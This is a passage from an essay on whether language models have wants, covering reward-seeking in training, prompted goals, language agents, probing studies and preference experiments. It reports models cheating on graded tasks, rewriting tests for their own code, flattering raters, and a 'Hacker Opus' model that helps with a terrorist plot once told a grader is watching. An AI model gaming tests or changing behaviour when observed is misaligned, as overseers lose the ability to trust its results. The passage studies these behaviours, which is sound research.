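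Even so, the promise experiment comes close to meeting Nesov's test. The late version's action depends on what it believes the action will earn, which is good evidence that the grader's approval was one of its goals in that setting. The experiment doesn't show whether the model wanted approval for its own sake. A model might please its grader only to avoid being changed by further training, and the definition of reward-seeking deliberately covers both cases. Researchers could try to tell them apart by convincing a model that the grader will still score its work but that nobody will use the scores. The model should then keep pleasing the grader if it wants approval for its own sake, but would have no reason to if it only wants to avoid modification.

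The grader's approval is also different from the reward number. If a model believed it could raise the number even while the grader marked its work as a failure, we could tell from its choice which of the two it wanted.

### Why reward-seeking spreads

Reward-seeking, the strategy of finding out what the grader rewards, can work on almost any task, while a habit such as checking the units in a physics problem works only on some. Suppose training lasts 1,000 steps, and each step on which a strategy is useful multiplies its weight by 1.01. If all the tasks are of one kind, reward-seeking and the habit that suits those tasks both grow about 21,000-fold, so their relative weights don't change. If there are ten equally common kinds of task, each with its own habit, each habit grows only about 2.7-fold, while reward-seeking still grows about 21,000-fold. Reward-seeking could then end up stronger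 than each habit even if it started out a thousand times weaker.

*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which reasoning about reward can come to dominate even if it is unlikely at the start of training. The less likely it is at the start, the more varied the training has to be.

In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues set out a more general framework in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. Their method, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. If so, adding variety may reduce one of the two kinds of failure and increase the other. Putting the coin in different places should teach a CoinRun agent to go for the coin, but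 a model that already understands graders may learn from varied tasks that pleasing the grader works in all of them.

A model may also seek reward only in some settings. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment from August 2026 in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, many of which encouraged cheating. The resulting model, Hacker Opus, cheated often on graded tasks. It did no worse than the ordinary model on ethical tests unrelated to hacking or grading, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot. But it would comply with requests like that if the researchers told it that it was being graded and made a grader clearly visible.

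## Wants in language models

A language model's apparent wants often depend on what it has just read. Hacker Opus, for example, behaved differently when researchers told it that a grader was watching. The same model may also be helping one person plan a wedding while it helps another write a eulogy. So when we ask what a language model wants, we first have to say whether we mean the model in general or the model in a particular conversation.

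### The network, the character and the whole system

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. As Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, it turns each token into a long list of numbers and revises these lists layer after layer, so that each reflects the tokens before it. It then calculates a probability for every possible next token. A program picks a likely one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model is first trained to predict existing text. People or other AI systems then rate its answers, and further training makes highly rated answers more likely.

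A want attributed to a language model could belong to the network itself, a set of numbers that is the same for every user. It could belong to the character the text presents, such as a helpful assistant or the villain of a story. Or it could belong to the whole running system, which includes the network, its prompt, any stored notes and any tools it can use.

Suppose a tenant and a landlord each ask the same model to negotiate the rent of the same flat. One conversation steers towards a low rent and the other towards a high one. Neither conversation affects the other, whereas a person with conflicting wants can weigh them against each other. It makes more sense to say that there are two systems with one want each than that the network wants the rent to be both low and high.

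A character's goals can also differ from the system's. If a novelist asks for the next scene of a murder story, the murderer may want to hide the knife, but the system will let the police find it if the novelist asks for that instead. This difference matters less if a program carries out whatever the murderer decides to do, because the whole system then steers towards the murderer's goals. Some researchers therefore regard the network as a substrate for agents rather than an agent itself. They think it could run a character with strong goals even if it had none of its own.

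If the network has wants of its own, they should show up whatever the prompt is. Accurate next-token prediction is a weak candidate for such a want, even though the first phase of training selected for it. The network no longer receives a score when people use it. If it wanted its predictions to be accurate, it could write something very easy to predict, such as the same word over and over, but it has no general tendency to do this. The grader's approval is a better candidate, at least for models like the late version of o3, which sided with the grader across many coding tasks.

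### Goals that come from a prompt

Soares argued that anything that succeeds at long, difficult tasks will want things, in the sense that it keeps steering towards some outcome despite obstacles. In 2023 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that arguments about AI risk require a different sense of wanting.

To test whether a system that gives good advice on maximizing X wants X, Christiano would ask it how to maximize Y. If it gives good advice about Y too, it was only using its knowledge of cause and effect. He accepted that a language model asked to achieve X will suggest ways around obstacles, and will often succeed if someone connects it to the right equipment. But its users can change what it wants by changing the prompt, whereas arguments about AI risk depend on people being unable to control an AI's goals or test for them. Christiano thought Soares moved from the harmless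 kind of wanting to the dangerous kind without showing that one leads to the other.

Another participant answered by quoting an earlier comment in which Soares had discussed AI systems that only give advice. Since nobody can plan a long project completely in advance, Soares argued, an adviser asked for such a plan could respond in four ways:

- It finds no plan.
- It runs out of memory or time.
- It gives a plan that includes running another reasoner as events unfold.
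- It asks for new observations at every step and recommends one action at a time.

In the first two cases, the adviser is useless. In the others, Soares said, some system is still steering the project, and people need to make sure this system has the right goals.

The fourth case is inconclusive because the steering may come from how people use the adviser. Suppose a project takes six months and a person reviews the AI's work every hour, rating how well it seems to serve the project. One commenter pointed out that this might produce an AI that wants good hourly ratings but doesn't care how the project ends. The AI and its reviewer would together steer towards the result, as a company can when its employees mainly want to please their bosses.

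Others defended Soares by arguing that a want need not be hidden or uncontrollable. An AI that wants whatever its prompt asks for may be very safe, but it still wants something. Soares could also point to a second claim in his essay, that the target a system pursues well need not be the one its makers trained it on or the one its user asked for. Christiano's question about Y might not reveal such a target, since a system that wanted approval might give good advice about both X and Y.

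A prompted goal can still be a goal, even though Christiano is right that it is not enough for the arguments about risk. The hungry dog wants its dinner even though a vet's drug could take away its appetite. Many human wants also disappear without a struggle. One commenter compared them to a pie-making business that forms when pies are profitable and closes without resistance when they are not. Yudkowsky and Soares's later definition, in a supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, requires a system to anticipate obstacles, adapt and stay focused, which a prompted system can do for the length of one task.

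Christiano thought that a system which earns high reward in many settings is particularly likely to want reward, or something that reliably goes with it. The network itself would have this want, and a new prompt would not remove it. So the tenant's negotiator can want a low rent while the network underneath wants a high rating, and the tenant can control only the first want.

### A desire written in a file

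The most direct case for saying that some of these systems have desires concerns language agents, which are programs built around a language model. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, discuss a simulated town called Smallville that Park and colleagues created in 2023. Each of its residents has a written description of its job, relationships and goals, and acts as follows:

1. It records what it observes as sentences in a file, its memory stream.
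2. The language model, GPT-3.5, scores how important each memory is and picks out the ones that matter now.
3. The model draws more general conclusions from them, for example about the resident's values.
4. The model writes a plan for the day, which it can revise as things happen.

One resident's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. This resident met all the others, invited them, asked what they would like to do at the party, and used their suggestions.

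Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that almost all of the theories of belief and desire they consider imply that language agents can have both. They emphasize representationalism, on which beliefs and desires depend on an agent's internal structure, because most philosophers of mind probably accept some form of it about belief. The party bears most directly on what they call narrow dispositionalism, which includes Robert Stalnaker's version of the belief-based theory of desire. The resident's beliefs are the sentences in its memory stream, and its desires are the sentences there that state what it desires. Given those beliefs, it acted in ways that would tend to produce a successful party. Some philosophers add that a desire directs attention, and the residents meet this condition too, because they consider their goals when deciding whether to attend to something new. The resident also counts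 as wanting the party under the intentional stance, since without that goal there would be little to connect its many conversations.

On this account, the desire belongs to the whole system. If someone deleted the sentence about the party from the file, along with every later note that mentioned it, the resident would no longer want a party, even though the network would be unchanged.

Changing "party" to "funeral" in the file would change what the resident does, because the network responds to what the words are used for. In this respect the sentence differs from the numbers on a thermostat's dial, which could be repainted without changing how the thermostat behaves. This difference is a reply to the objection that the desire's content is borrowed, like that of the numbers, because the sentence is about a party only through English speakers' use of the words.

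On the hedonic theory of desire, an agent desires something only if it is disposed to feel pleasure when that thing seems to come about. If this theory is true and the residents are not conscious, the argument fails. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that we can conceive of someone who acts from duty and takes no pleasure in it. They also think that if aliens contacted us, we could know that they had beliefs and desires without being sure whether they were conscious. These replies are convincing if the question is whether a system has a goal. As with Radioman, someone who insists that desires require feelings can accept that the resident has a goal and just refuse to call it a desire.

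The argument from dispositions could also fail even if Stalnaker's theory is correct. The theory concerns what an agent would do in many possible circumstances, and one successful party is evidence about only a few of them. If the resident would have forgotten the party as soon as the café was unavailable, it was at most weakly disposed to bring one about. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini note that, on such theories, even a simple system trained by reward might have beliefs. Anyone who finds that absurd has a reason to doubt these theories.

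### What best explains a model's words

Without notes and tools, a language model only writes text. In *What are large language models doing*, Frankish (2024) asks whether it is also conversing with us. People have reasons for what they say in conversation. For example, they ask a question because they want to know something and believe the other person may be able to tell them. If a model asks which city a user lives in, we can test whether it has a reason of this kind by seeing whether it uses the answer and stops asking once it has been told.

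A sceptic could compare a language model to a library, which wants nothing and whose books are about things only because their authors used words to refer to those things. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) raises the "novel reference problem" for this comparison. Suppose a user describes a beetle that nobody has named, and the model calls it the dusk-lantern beetle and then uses the name correctly. No earlier writer used that name for that beetle, so the model cannot have copied the name's meaning from one.

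The argument that the model therefore has desires depends on interpretationism, a view like Dennett's, on which a system has whatever beliefs and desires best explain its behaviour. It is easier to explain the model's use of the name by supposing that it intends to refer to the beetle than by describing the calculations in the network. If interpretationism is true, this is direct evidence that the model has beliefs, desires and intentions.

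Even people who are unsure about interpretationism should give the argument some weight. Suppose someone thinks interpretationism is 40 per cent likely to be true. She also thinks that novel reference raises the probability that models have desires from 50 to 80 per cent if interpretationism is true, and makes no difference if it is false. Her overall probability should then rise by 0.4 × 30, or 12 percentage points.

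Someone could resist the argument by giving a better explanation that doesn't involve the model's intentions. Perhaps the name refers to the beetle because the user adopts it, just as a parent might choose a baby's name by sticking a pin in a list, even though the pin has no intentions. This explanation seems less plausible when the model chooses a name that suits the beetle and explains the choice, but even then we need to attribute only a modest desire to the model, such as a desire to do what the user asked.

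Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue in the opposite direction. They hold that a model's words could have literal meanings only if the model had certain kinds of intentions, and that it cannot plausibly have them. They conclude that what it writes is meaningless, however easily we read meaning into it. Both sides connect the meaning of the words with the model's intentions, so someone confident that "dusk-lantern beetle" refers to the beetle has a reason to accept the intentions, and someone confident that the model has no such intentions has a reason to deny that the name refers to anything. It is easier to be confident about the name because the user can find the beetle with it, but that may show only what the name means to the user.

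Goldstein and Levinstein think there is strong evidence that language models represent the world, but they are more cautious about whether the models have desires. To have desires, a model would need outputs stable enough to be best explained as promoting goals. They found models' behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive. Their argument would fail if small changes in how a game was described made the model pursue a different goal.

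List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, makes the most general case, arguing that a system has free will if it meets three conditions. It must be an intentional agent, which acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. It must have more than one course of action open to it, and its beliefs and desires must make the difference to what it does. Following Dennett, he thinks we should judge whether a system meets these conditions by whether we have good explanatory reasons to view it this way. He does not try to settle whether any present system meets them.

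List argues that an AI system's being only a computer is no objection to saying it has goals, because a person is only a collection of cells, none of which has a mind. The case for a particular system would fail if an explanation without goals worked as well, as it does for a thermostat. List's condition on causes is also a useful addition to Dennett's account. A sleepwalker may do something that looks purposeful, but we don't hold him responsible, because his beliefs and desires did not control it. We can check this condition for the resident of Smallville by editing the file, but to check it for a goal that nobody wrote down, researchers would have to find the state inside the network and change it.

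### From understanding to wanting

In 2022 Li and colleagues looked for representations of a game board inside a small language model, Othello-GPT. They trained the model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board, and it learned to produce mostly legal moves. They then trained separate classifiers, called probes, to read the state of each of the 64 squares from the network's internal activity. The probes were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time.

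A probe that recovers the board from the network's activity might be extracting the list of moves and computing the board from it, so its success alone does not show that the network uses a representation of the board. To test whether it does, the researchers changed the network's internal activity to what it would have been if a square had held a different piece. The network then predicted moves that suited the altered board, including some that were illegal on the real board.

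Goldstein and Levinstein treat training as a form of selection, and they think a model's internal states can satisfy a teleosemantic theory. If training kept the part of Othello-GPT that tracks the board because it improved the model's predictions, then tracking the board is that part's function.

James Diacoumis reaches a more limited conclusion about ordinary language models. He argues that their internal states can mean something, but that a model's state for "dog" tracks how people write about dogs, and tracks dogs only at second hand. He contrasts a model with the man in Searle's Chinese Room, who knows no Chinese and follows a rule book to answer notes in Chinese. The man was given his rules, and no feedback from the world adjusts them. A model's rules result from a long process of optimization, which is why its states can have meaning. But the state for "dog" guides only the production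 of more text, whereas a frog's signal guides its tongue towards a fly. Diacoumis treats a model's invented facts as misrepresentations, like the frog's response to a pellet.

Second-hand contact may matter more than he allows, since most people know about the Moon's far side only from pictures and descriptions and can still think about it. His argument is also weaker for a model that can see images or control a robot.

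A language model's understanding does not show that it wants anything. Othello-GPT represents the board but makes no attempt to win, because its training scored it for predicting the next move. Language models can also represent purposes without having them. In 2023 Musker and Pavlick gave GPT-4 short stories about objects such as a bundle of cloth on a stick, and asked whether each object was, say, a mop. GPT-4 was less likely to call it a mop if its maker had not meant it for wiping up water, and even less likely if it had the wrong structure or someone used it wrongly. People judge such cases in a similar way. GPT-4 evidently had some grasp of what mops are for, but it did not have the purpose of cleaning anything itself.

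On Millikan's theory, a state is a desire only if its function is to guide behaviour to bring about what it represents. The first phase of training seems unable to produce such states, because the model's prediction has no effect on what comes next in the training text, just as AlexNet's label for one image has no effect on the next image. Training therefore favours states that help the model predict the text, and none that help it make something happen.

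The second phase, by contrast, rewards answers for their effects. If training preserves a state because it leads to working code or a satisfied rater, producing that result can be the state's function. So Diacoumis's argument does extend to wanting, but it then depends on a kind of training that his account of understanding doesn't need. He himself says that models flatter because they have been optimized to please human judges.

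Explaining goals that come from a prompt takes a further step. Suppose a user asks an agent to find a cello teacher in Leeds, a request that never came up in training. The agent, like the chameleon's skin, may enter a new state whose function comes from an old mechanism. If training preserved that mechanism because it produced what people requested, the new state has the function of finding a cello teacher. The want belongs to the network and the prompt together, because the network's history gives the state its function and the prompt gives it its content.

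Training may instead have preserved the mechanism because it made raters believe they had got what they asked for. In that case, its function might be to produce a convincing list of teachers, whether or not those teachers exist. Redwood's models, which rewrote the tests for their own code, show how far these two functions can diverge. We cannot tell which function a mechanism has just by observing that the model usually does what users ask.

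### Experiments on effort and preference

A model that falls short of a goal may be unable to reach it or may not be trying very hard. In 2025 Everitt and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities by testing a model's abilities one at a time to estimate the best it could do. Suppose a model has to build a tall tower from blocks of uncertain height. Its tower would be 20 centimetres tall if it acted at random and 60 if it used all its abilities. If the tower is 50 centimetres tall, the model has gone (50 − 20) ÷ (60 − 20), or three-quarters, of the way from chance to its best.

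One study tested models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on tasks that required gathering information, mental effort and carrying out a plan. Most of the models did not make full use of their abilities, and urging them to try harder made only a moderate difference. Each model used its abilities to a fairly consistent degree across tasks.

That consistency suggests that the degree of effort is a property of the network and not just of a particular prompt. But the researchers supplied the goals, so the experiment measures how strongly a model pursues a goal it is given and provides little evidence about what it would pursue unasked. A score below 1 also doesn't show that a model does not want the result, since people who want a tall tower can measure carelessly too.

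Other experiments ask models what they prefer. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues gave language models many pairs of possible outcomes and asked which they would rather have. They then looked for a single scale of value that would explain the answers. Their model gives each outcome an average value μ and a spread σ, and predicts that

probability of choosing A over B = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) ÷ √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

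Φ uses the normal distribution to convert the result into a probability. If A's average value is 1, B's is 0 and both spreads are 1, the formula gives about 76 per cent. Such a scale cannot fit well if a model firmly prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' choices fitted a scale better and contained fewer such cycles.

Coherent answers are evidence of a real pattern, since a random device would not give them, but they do not show what the pattern belongs to. The model might be reporting what its assistant character would prefer, just as an actor who plays a miser well will answer consistently as the miser. Researchers could check by giving the model a different character and seeing which preferences survive. They could also give it tools and see whether it acts on its answers even when doing so gets in the way of its task. This second test matters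 because a ranking that affects only the model's answers to questions about rankings barely counts as a want.

The answers may also depend on how researchers ask. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that small changes in a question's format could alter the preferences that language models expressed. Some apparent preferences also depended on forcing a choice, since the models often said they had no preference between two outcomes when they were allowed to. On those questions the models resemble Dennett's customer, who had no particular number of baked beans in mind.
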